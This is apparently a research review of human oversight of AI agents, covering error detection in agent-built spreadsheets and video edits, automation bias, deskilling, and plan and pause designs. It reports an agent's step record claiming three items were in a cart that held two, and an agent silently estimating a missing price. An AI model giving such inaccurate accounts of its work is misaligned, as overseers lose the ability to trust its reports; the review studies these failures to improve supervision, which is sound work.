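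*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a similar problem in scientific peer review. In one experiment, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper, and 68% of them failed to notice that its results didn't support its conclusions.

More reviewers catch more errors, but the gain is limited. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko had 60 undergraduates look for eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%, but no group found an error that all its members had missed.

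If three people each had an independent 63% chance of finding an error, at least one of them would find it 95% of the time:

1 − 0.37³ ≈ 0.95

The groups caught 83% of the errors, so people seem to miss many of the same ones because some are hard for everyone. A second or third reviewer will mostly find the same easy errors again, and each spends the full time on the review.

### Errors made by AI

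In all of these experiments, people were looking for errors that researchers had planted or that other people might make. An agent may make a different mix of errors. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) argues that AI may reduce small slips, such as typing mistakes, while introducing errors that it repeats consistently. A formula that is wrong in the same way in all 3,653 columns doesn't stand out from its neighbours as a slip in one cell does. But the analyst needs to understand that formula only once to find every instance.

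The most direct evidence on people checking agents comes from another kind of work, finding information on websites. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each. In the first, employees of a large technology company gave an agent three jobs at once and could watch and correct it. One job was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

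In the second study, the participants only had to judge whether a finished answer was correct. The researchers gave them one of three summaries of the agent's work:

| Summary shown | Wrong answers judged properly | Correct answers judged properly |
|---|---|---|
| A flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| A written account linked to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| A list of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

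People often accepted bad work but seldom rejected good work. Many who accepted bad work said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process. But an agent can carry out a sensible plan badly. People caught the smallest share of mistakes when they used the flowchart, which drew the most attention to the plan. The flowchart and the other summaries covered different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

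In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display based on what they had learned. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The display would look successful if judged only by the usual measures of time and satisfaction.

The best evidence from spreadsheets is just as small. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, 16 people, mostly graduate students, did one Excel task with an ordinary agent and another with an agent that paused after each step to explain it. They found an average of 2.12 problems when using the stepwise agent and 1.75 when using the ordinary one, but the first figure includes problems the tool pointed out. The researchers don't report whether the difference was statistically significant. The finished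 spreadsheets met only about half of the task requirements in both conditions (53% and 50%).

The participants said they understood the stepwise agent much better, and their explanations of its work were richer. But one participant said they trusted it more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Although understanding an agent's steps can make its work easier to check, it can also make people feel that they have already checked it.

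### Missed cuts and continuity faults in video

Research on video has studied viewers more than editors. Levin and Simons (1997), in *Failure to Detect Changes to Attended Objects in Motion Pictures*, showed ten people a short film of a conversation with nine deliberate continuity errors, such as objects that changed between shots. Only one person noticed any. When the viewers watched again, knowing there were changes to find, they noticed about two of the nine on average.

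People can even miss the cuts themselves. Smith and Henderson (2008), in *Edit Blindness*, asked viewers to press a button whenever they saw a cut in scenes from feature films. The viewers missed about a quarter of the cuts between two views of the same scene, and about a third when the cut coincided with a sudden movement. Editors place cuts on movements so that viewers won't notice them.

These results suggest that someone following the story of an agent's cut is likely to miss a glass that refills itself between shots. An editor knows where such faults occur, can step through the cut frame by frame, and can watch a one-minute commercial several times, looking for something different each time. She would surely do better than Levin and Simons's viewers, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

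Timeline-Bench measured which cut editors preferred, not how many faults they caught. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known faults in agents' cuts, such as a wrong name in a caption or a reaction shot from another conversation, and give those cuts to editors who have no reference edit. Until someone does, claims about how well editors supervise video agents are mostly guesswork.

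### Why low effort is ambiguous

An easy review can mean that the agent did good work or that the reviewer hardly looked. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates this with two analysts who each use AI to draft a one-page brief with figures from company filings, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. The first analyst checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes.

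The second analyst saved far more time on the task itself, but Lijo thinks this analyst has saved nothing yet, because someone will have to deal with the two wrong figures later. The NASA-TLX would also leave out that later work. The second analyst would report low mental demand and low effort and, unaware of the errors, would probably also report good performance. All three ratings lower the workload score.

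In an experiment that Lijo cites, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the AI model handled badly. Consultants with AI were faster than those without it, but 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

Effort ratings mean little without detection rates from the same people on the same jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two analysts each review ten workbooks with one fault in each. The first finds nine faults and rates the effort at 70, and the second finds four and rates it at 35. If each missed fault adds 50 hours of work later, the first analyst's reviews lead to 50 extra hours and the second's to 300. The analyst who reported less effort created more work, though someone else may have to do it.

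Effort doesn't guarantee good checking either. A reviewer can spend an afternoon tracing formulas in a large workbook and still miss the tab that the agent never opened. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, people caught the most errors with the summary they spent the longest on, an average of 542 seconds on wrong answers. But they caught fewer errors with the flowchart than with the written account, even though they spent longer on the flowchart (427 seconds against 294).

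### When people bother to check

People sometimes check less because they decide that checking isn't worth the effort, not because their attention lapses. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* summarises an account of this by Vasconcelos and colleagues. In that account, people rely less on wrong answers when an explanation makes the answer easy to verify, but accept whatever the AI produced when verifying takes more effort than it seems to be worth.

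An analyst can decide to skip review by the same reasoning as an employer. Suppose another hour of tracing formulas would save 2.5 hours of later repairs on average. If she expects to do only a tenth of those repairs herself, she would spend an hour to save herself 15 minutes, so it makes sense for her to skip the check. A company can therefore get poor checking even from people who aren't complacent.

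One remedy is cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. For example, the tool can ask for their own answer before it shows the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced people's reliance on wrong AI answers, but that people preferred the less demanding systems even though they did worse with them.

That preference suggests that satisfaction surveys can be misleading. If an employer asks analysts which of two review tools they prefer or find less demanding, they may well choose the one that lets more errors through.

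### Do more reliable agents need less checking?

A natural reply to all of this is that the problem will shrink as agents improve, since people can safely check good work less. Lijo's paper includes a simple model that makes the reply precise. A reviewer looks for a fault that takes five minutes to find on average, if there is one. Repairing it takes ten minutes, and letting it through costs 600 minutes later. She keeps checking until another minute is no longer worth it, which happens when the chance that a fault is still there has fallen to

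5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

That stopping point doesn't depend on how good the agent is. A worse agent only means that she takes longer to reach it.

| Share of drafts with a fault | Best checking time | Share still faulty after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes does save this reviewer nearly 12 minutes a draft. But she checks less as the agent improves, so the client gets no fewer errors until the agent is so reliable that she should stop checking altogether.

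The model assumes that a worker will find any fault if she keeps looking, but the spreadsheet experiments suggest otherwise. If some of the agent's faults are omissions that she would never find in the workbook, extra checking won't remove them. A more reliable agent would make fewer of them, which would improve the final product as well as save time.

A reviewer also has to know how reliable the agent is. In the model, one who believes the agent is ten times more accurate than it is appears to save about 12 minutes a task, but loses about 33 once the extra errors are counted. If she believes it is ten times less accurate than it is, she loses only about 7 minutes, so trusting an agent too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not people. When he told them the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, they checked seven fewer of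 the nine figures in each brief. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate.

Human reviewers would also be more likely to miss each error if errors were rare. In image-search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Targets became 50 times rarer, but misses fell only about twelvefold, from 3.5 to 0.3 per 100 images. A more reliable agent would still leave fewer errors in the finished work, but the reduction would be smaller than its accuracy suggests.

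Checking would also become less rewarding. Suppose that 2% of workbooks are faulty and that a two-hour review catches 60% of the faults. An analyst who reviews 100 workbooks spends 200 hours and finds 1.2 faults on average. The reviews are worth doing only if a missed fault does more harm than losing about 167 hours of work, as it might when a client relies on the valuation. The analyst then has to stay alert through 98 reviews of workbooks that have no faults.

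Before people can justify no longer checking an agent's work, someone has to establish how often it fails. In Lijo's example, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty takes 352 consecutive thorough checks that find no faults. An analyst who receives one workbook a day would need about sixteen months, and the agent would have been replaced several times by then.

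## Does expertise make review easier, and does it last?

Experienced people catch more of an AI system's mistakes than beginners do, and they get more work out of an agent with each instruction. But they still accept many wrong answers, and on some jobs AI helps them little. It is less clear whether their skill lasts once they review more work than they produce. In one study, doctors who used AI on some days got worse at working without it on other days. Another study found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using it.

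### Why review might be easier or harder for an expert

An expert knows roughly what a good result looks like before she opens the file. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes how doctors store much of their knowledge as "illness scripts", which link the causes of a disease to its symptoms and let doctors recognise familiar cases quickly. People can hold only about four chunks of information in working memory, but an expert's chunks are bigger. An experienced modeller sees forty rows of numbers as a single debt schedule, which leaves her more working memory than an occasional spreadsheet user has for judging whether the workbook is right.

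Expertise could also make review harder, because help designed for people who don't know the material can get in the way of people who do. Cognitive load researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. Beginners in algebra learn more from reading a worked solution than from struggling with the problem, because searching for a solution would fill their working memory. Once they know the method, they learn more by solving the problem themselves, and having to read the solution and match it to what they already know becomes a burden. An agent's careful explanation of a routine depreciation schedule could be a similar burden for a modeller who would have built the schedule in five minutes.

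Experts also have less time to save because they work faster. In the earlier example, a workbook took nine hours by hand and 2.5 hours to brief and review, so an agent whose failures had to be rebuilt needed to succeed 28% of the time to break even. If a seasoned modeller can build the workbook in six hours but still needs 2.5 hours to brief and review, the agent has to succeed 42% of the time. To get back to 28%, she has to review the workbook in 70 minutes instead of two hours. So expertise has to speed up her review more than it speeds up her building, or she gains less from the agent than a slower colleague does. This may partly explain why the experienced developers in METR's first trial took longer with AI.

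### Radiologists given wrong advice

The clearest test of experts as reviewers is in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

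| Radiologists | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate the image correctly, but they still got more than half of those images wrong.

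An expert reviewer's value is therefore hard to see when the AI is usually right. At the experiment's 30% error rate, the least experienced group would be correct on about 62% of images and the most experienced on about 71%. If the AI were wrong 2% of the time and people reacted to it in the same way, the scores would be about 79% and 82%. An employer who looked only at average accuracy would see little reason to pay for the experienced reviewer, even though that reviewer would still catch more than twice as many of the AI's mistakes.

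The exact figures probably don't apply to real clinics. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been harder, which would make the effect of the wrong suggestions look larger than it was.

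Experts can also miss what a system leaves out. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. An analyst may likewise search less carefully for a missing lease when an agent has already given her a list.

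Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to protect users from them. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, but those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

### Consultants on both sides of AI's ability

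The experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues discussed earlier, in which consultants with AI gave more wrong answers, also compared people of different skill. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports on 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants who worked either with GPT-4, the best model available at the time, or without AI. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. People find it hard to see because tasks that seem equally difficult to them can lie on opposite sides.

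About half of the consultants developed ideas for new products, a job well within the model's ability. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an initial test improved by 31%, compared with 11% for those in the top half.

The other consultants analysed a business problem using figures and interviews. The AI handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews.

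| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Rated coherence of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.33 |

The consultants who had the guide to prompting finished fastest, wrote the most coherent answers and were wrong most often. All of them were working in their own field, so they knew enough to find the point in the interviews, as most of the consultants without AI did. The ones with AI probably felt the job had become easier, since they spent up to 30% less time on it.

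GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models might well solve that problem. But newer agents still have the boundary on harder jobs, and a reviewer has to guess which side of it each part of a workbook is on.

### Jobs where experts gain more

Beginners don't always gain the most from AI. Crowston and Bolici's *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* reviews studies that separated workers by skill, and the results depend on which tasks are left for people to do.

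In one study, 5,179 customer support workers used an assistant that suggested answers and documents during chats. Its suggestions to beginners were close to what their best colleagues would have said. Workers resolved 14% more problems an hour on average, but novices and low-skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved.

Medical coders, who assign billing codes to patients' records, showed the opposite pattern in a study that compared 80 coders using an AI system with 468 working without it. The system proposed codes for the coders to accept or reject. Everyone who used it worked faster, but the more experienced coders gained the most because they could judge the proposed codes more quickly. Their work was mostly review, so it is closer to the analyst's job than customer support is. But each decision was small, and coders could check it against the record in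 front of them.

Experts can also be worse reviewers than beginners. In another experiment, recruiters evaluated job applications with AI systems of different accuracy. Those with the less accurate system tended to read the applications themselves and made better judgments than those who followed the more accurate one. Among recruiters with the more accurate system, the experienced ones did worse than the less experienced. This suggests that experience makes people more likely to become complacent and skip the reading when the system seems good.

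In a study of 429 sales agents, an AI coach listened to their calls and gave advice. The middle-ranked agents improved the most. The lowest-ranked agents received more suggestions than they could absorb, and they improved when the researchers reduced the number. The top agents disliked taking advice from AI.

### Experienced users of agents

The largest body of evidence about agents comes from Anthropic, which sells them. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how expert the person seemed at that task. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she states exactly which rules a reconciliation script must follow and catches the month-end case it gets wrong.

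| Measure | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per instruction | 5 | 12 |
| Words the agent produced per instruction | 600 | 3,200 |
| Sessions that ended in verified success | 15% | About 30% |
| Verified success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% |
| Troubled sessions that the person abandoned | 19% | 5–7% |

At these rates, a novice needs 12 instructions to get 60 actions out of the agent and an expert needs five. That saves the expert some briefing, but she has about five times as much to review after each instruction. Most of the improvement came between novices and intermediate users, who did nearly as well as experts. Being a software engineer mattered much less than understanding the problem. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

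Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value and month, but its ratings of expertise and success are partly circular. One sign of expertise was the user correcting Claude more often than Claude corrected the user, and one sign of success was the user saying the work was good. A session in which the user missed a silent error and thanked Claude could therefore count as a success. The analysis also did not measure effort.

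Experience with the tool changes how people supervise it. The Decoder reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let Claude Code run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions. According to notes on that study at jc-aiwiki, the share rises to more than 40% after about 750 sessions, while the rate at which people interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Both rates can rise together because beginners approve each step and so have less need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see something wrong.

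Supervising by approving fewer steps and interrupting more probably takes less effort, because approving steps takes attention and seldom changes anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. But long-term users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder jobs, and approve less because they have become complacent. The data can't separate these explanations. Most people who disliked the agent had also stopped using it long before their 750th session.

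Supervision also depends partly on personal habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. About half gave agents high independence in testing (53%) and documentation (51%), compared with 34% in planning. But the ratings varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. Two analysts who receive the same workbook from the same agent may therefore supervise the agent very differently.

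### What professional editors see in an AI-made advertisement

The clearest evidence of what expert reviewers know beyond the brief comes from video editing. In *How Do Professional Editors Evaluate the Editing Quality of AI-Generated Cinematic Video*, Law, Li and Narechania (2026) had an AI system produce 70 fifteen-second advertisements for 35 real brands, using a language model to plan the shots and a video model to generate them. Six editors with five to thirteen years' experience then wrote down what worked, what didn't and what they would change, and explained their comments in interviews. The researchers grouped the comments under six criteria. The counts below include both praise and criticism.

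| What the editors judged | Advertisements discussed | A fault that one editor found |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 46 of 70 | A key turns in the ignition before the driver has walked to the car |
| Sound and picture together | 51 | An opening so quiet that the editor checked whether her sound was on |
| Composition and graphics | 41 | A caption covers the model's face |
| Continuity between shots | 39 | The camera moves towards a flower, then stops dead at the cut to a face |
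| Message and brand | 38 | A Nike shoe appears in an advertisement for Lululemon |
| Pacing | 30 | Quick cuts disturb a restful advertisement about sleep |

A client could have put some of this in the brief, but few clients would think to write that the driver should reach the car before starting it. Other faults come from following an instruction too closely. Law and colleagues had measured 99 real advertisements and told the planner that an average shot lasts 1.2 seconds. That pace suits a sports brand, and one editor praised the rapid cutting in an Under Armour advertisement, but it doesn't suit an advertisement meant to make people feel sleepy. The client could add an exception for relaxing products, but the next advertisement would need another. An editor doesn't have to list the exceptions in advance because she can feel that a cut is wrong when she sees it.

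The editors often knew how to fix a fault as soon as they saw it. In a Gatorade advertisement, someone claps chalk dust into the air between shots of a runner and a boxer. One editor said the chalk had nothing to do with either sport, and suggested opening on a gymnast's eye, then showing the chalk, then the gymnast on the bars. A beginner might notice that the sequence was odd but not know how to fix it. Expertise may therefore save more effort in fixing work than in reviewing it.

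The editors mostly looked for the same things. All six discussed sound, composition, continuity and pacing, and five discussed story and message. Law and colleagues note that several of these criteria match established film theory, such as the editor Walter Murch's six rules for a good cut. Editors who share criteria could still disagree about a particular video, but the study can't show how often they would, because they wrote 70 critiques for 70 advertisements. In what appears to be the same Aperol advertisement, one editor objected that a waiter delivers the drinks before anyone has made them, and another that several shots of the drink had identical framing.

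The mostly junior editors in Timeline-Bench often disagreed about which of two cuts was better. If experienced editors disagree as much, a second expert's review will often produce a different list of changes, and someone will have to choose between the two. Reviewing a workbook with a definite right answer doesn't require this extra work.

Law and colleagues didn't ask the editors to rate their effort and had no beginners to compare them with. The advertisements were made entirely of generated video, so the editors had no raw footage to search for better takes.

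### Seasoned modellers and occasional spreadsheet users

For spreadsheets, a direct test would give the same agent-built workbook to seasoned modellers and occasional users, then measure how many faults each group finds and how tired it leaves them. The nearest evidence here is a study, described by Crowston and Bolici, of 97 analysts who rate mutual funds and write reports to explain their ratings. Analysts who could see an algorithm's rating and the factors behind it made better recommendations in simple cases, but their explanations got worse. This was especially true of junior analysts, who found it hard to fit the algorithm's result into their own thinking and wrote shorter, less coherent reports.

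An analyst who signs off on an agent's valuation may have to explain to a client why the growth rate is 4%. A senior analyst can compare the figure with those of companies she has valued before, but a junior may know only that the agent chose it and have to work out a reason afterward.

Expertise should help more with some faults than with others. A patient occasional user can find a misread instruction, but only someone who knows how companies finance themselves is likely to notice an unused credit line. Experience in building models doesn't guarantee good checking, since the experienced spreadsheet developers in one of Panko's studies missed many simple planted errors.

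### Does the skill survive?

An expert reviewer learned her trade by doing the work that the agent now does. If she stops doing it, she may lose some of the skill that made her a good reviewer.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and researchers judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it or not depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, so doctors found adenomas in about one fewer patient out of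 every 17. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study has no control group, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were somewhat younger and more often men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so the loss was mainly in less dangerous growths. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against blaming AI alone.

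In a published letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) dispute what the decline means, calling it "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and shift their attention elsewhere, such as to checking that they have seen the whole bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for controlled trials.

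*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a trial. In Norway, 13 doctors performed about 5,000 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
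|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it and made no clear difference to the others. Afterwards, neither group was reliably better or worse than at the start. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two were unchanged.

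The trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary learning over two years could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also measured the Norwegian doctors after they had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on some days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary and disappear once people stop relying on AI.

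In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors performed better with AI, but there is no good evidence that they kept the improvement. Help that improves the work doesn't necessarily teach the worker, though it can if it is designed to. Crowston and Bolici cite a system whose explanations, based on experts' knowledge, improved novices' skills.

### What carries over to modelling and editing

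An analyst who uses an agent on most days and occasionally builds a workbook herself is in the position of the Polish doctors. Recovery after giving up AI doesn't help her if she never gives it up. She also loses more practice than they did, because the doctors still steered the instrument and looked at every image when they used AI, while an agent that delivers a finished workbook does all of the building.

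Crowston and Bolici describe a company whose accounting software, though much simpler than an AI agent, automated one process so thoroughly that its accountants could no longer do it themselves. The company discovered this when it switched to a less automated package, which disrupted its work. A spreadsheet team might similarly discover that nobody remembers how to build a complicated debt schedule when an agent gets one wrong.

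Judgment may last longer than technique. A video editor who reviews ten cuts a day still practises noticing when a shot runs too long, even if she forgets the keyboard shortcuts for trimming it. An analyst who reviews workbooks all week may become quicker at testing them than she was when she built them. Beginners are a harder case because they haven't yet developed that judgment. Anthropic's data suggest that a working grasp of the subject brings most of the benefit, but junior analysts still have to acquire it, and their seniors did so by building simple workbooks.

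Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the system switched off. A rough calculation can help an analyst judge when such practice would be worthwhile. In the earlier example, an agent saved her four hours on a nine-hour workbook. If she builds one workbook in ten by hand to stay in practice, she gives up four hours for every ten workbooks.

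Now suppose that without practice her reviewing would decline as much as the Polish doctors' detection did, by about a fifth. Instead of catching 60% of faulty workbooks, she would catch 47%. If each fault that she misses causes 50 hours of work later, the lost skill costs

0.13 × 50 = 6.5 hours per faulty workbook

The practice is worthwhile if it prevents that decline and more than about 6% of workbooks are faulty. On demanding jobs, more than 80% currently are.

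## Can the tool be designed so that review takes less effort?

Better design can make an agent's work quicker to review, but most of the designs researchers have tested move effort to another point in the job without clearly reducing it. Agreeing on a plan with the agent first means more questions at the start and less repair later. Pausing the agent as it works helps people understand what it did, but doesn't help them complete more of the task. The clearest improvement came from a tool for comparing video cuts, which halved the time editors needed and lowered their mental effort. None of these studies included people who did the job without AI.

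The designs differ in when they call on a person and what she has to judge:

| Design | When she has to pay attention | What she has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Review at the end | After the agent has finished | Whether the product is right |
| A plan agreed first | Before the agent starts | Whether its intentions are right |
| Pauses | While it works | Whether each step is right |
| A choice among alternatives | After it has made several versions | Which version is best |

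Plans and pauses are extra work on top of a final review, because someone still has to sign off the workbook or the edited video. They save effort only if they reduce the work of that review, or of the repairs after it, by more than they add.

### Reviewing the finished product

Agents usually return a record of their steps along with the product, which should save the reviewer some of the work of figuring out what they did. But participants who tried a web-search agent in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found its record long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. One participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes, read in the record that all three were in the cart, and believed it, although the cart held only two items.

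A shorter record can hide a mistake in one step. The researchers' final display listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. With it, the time people took fell by 0.65 standard deviations, a moderate gain. Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance among 12 people, while their confidence in the agent when they missed an error rose by 0.85.

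Reviewers also need to know which sources the agent never opened and what it looked for but didn't find. A list of the workbook tabs and hidden rows that the agent skipped would usually be short, and in the tenancy example it would probably have led the reviewer to the missing break clauses.

### Agreeing on a plan first

Microsoft researchers tested this design in Excel. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, 24 regular spreadsheet users each did one task with a plan mode and a similar one with an agent that started work at once. In plan mode, the agent first asks questions, such as what period a household budget should cover. It then writes a plan of at most seven short steps. The person can change the plan, run only the first few steps, or let the agent finish.

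| Average per task | With a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Turns of conversation | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the workbook | 1.4 | 2.2 |

People needed fewer rounds of repair with a plan but took 18% longer overall. The workbooks were similar either way, and people were about equally satisfied with them. Working with a plan would still take less total effort if each minute were at least 15% less demanding, but the researchers didn't measure workload. Participants preferred plan mode on nearly every question about creativity and collaboration, though they also said it drew more of their attention to the tool.

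Most of the benefit seems to have come from the agent's questions. Participants answered 88 of its 99 questions, and 44% of their requirements emerged this way. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly, though 14 praised the option. People who put many requirements in their first request enjoyed plan mode less than the ordinary agent. One participant felt that if planning took so much work, "I might as well just do that myself". An experienced analyst who writes thorough briefs may therefore gain little from plan mode.

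The tasks took minutes and were partly matters of taste, such as choosing a film, so the study can't show whether a plan prevents mistakes in a financial model. A plan might, since misread instructions were the most common cause of wrong answers in MBABench-2.0. An agent that asked how often the company pays its staff could have avoided the doubled salaries described earlier. But an agent that confidently misreads a clear instruction won't ask, so the person has to spot the misreading in the plan.

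People seem to be bad at telling an agent's flawed plans from its sound ones by reading them. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency or booking a flight. Three of the agent's plans were flawed and three were sound. People who could not edit the plans trusted both kinds about 87% of the time.

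Some of the flawed plans still worked, so trusting them was not always a mistake. But one plan combined two currency trades in a single step, and the agent always failed because it carried out only one trade. About 85% of these people trusted that plan too.

Editing didn't help much either. People improved the currency plan slightly, but they lowered the quality of the three sound plans from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Taking part in the planning also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration on the NASA-TLX. Stepping in during execution was more useful in one task, where the agent often picked the wrong travel itinerary, and success rose from about 5% to 22%.

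The agent in He and colleagues' study ran on GPT-3.5. Current agents write much better plans, but people haven't necessarily become better at spotting bad ones, and a more polished plan may be harder to doubt.

### Pausing at each decision

PISTA, the stepwise Excel agent tested in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, pauses when it changes data or formulas or makes a choice that affects later steps. It groups smaller operations because people in an early trial found very small steps tedious. At each pause, the person can ask about the step or correct it. A correction starts a new branch in which the agent redoes the later steps, and the old version remains available. Fifteen of the 16 participants used the branches.

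The richer explanations mentioned earlier averaged 4.38 substantive points with PISTA, compared with 2.94 with an ordinary agent. This may be useful to an analyst who has to defend a valuation to a client. Corrections were also shorter, at about 13 words instead of 28. Participants sent fewer prompts too, but the size of the drop is unclear because the paper gives the PISTA average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another, against 4.00 for the ordinary agent.

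PISTA didn't clearly improve the finished spreadsheets or the number of problems people found, though the study had so few people that it could have missed a modest gain. It's also unclear whether pausing lightens the mental load. The researchers asked about mental effort and plotted the answers, but they give no numbers in the text.

Arithmetic can help decide how often an agent should pause for review. Suppose an agent builds a workbook in 12 steps, and each step has a 5% chance of a mistake, which makes 0.6 mistakes on average. Each pause takes the analyst three minutes. A mistake spoils that step and every later one until the next pause, and each spoiled step takes her ten minutes to repair. Assume she always catches the mistake at that pause.

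| Steps between pauses | Minutes spent on pauses | Expected minutes of repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| 12 (one check at the end) | 3 | 39 | 42 |

In this example, a few pauses during the task work best, and pausing after every step is no better than checking once at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) uses a more careful model of the same kind to place the pauses. In a trial with 48 people, these pauses cut the time to complete a task by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

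If the agent redoes the later steps itself, as PISTA does, repairs take less time, so frequent pauses save less. At two minutes per spoiled step, the total is about 11 minutes with a single check at the end and 37 with a pause after every step. In that case, the best reason to pause is that a mistake may be easier to see in the step where it happens than in the finished workbook.

### When people stop reading the prompts

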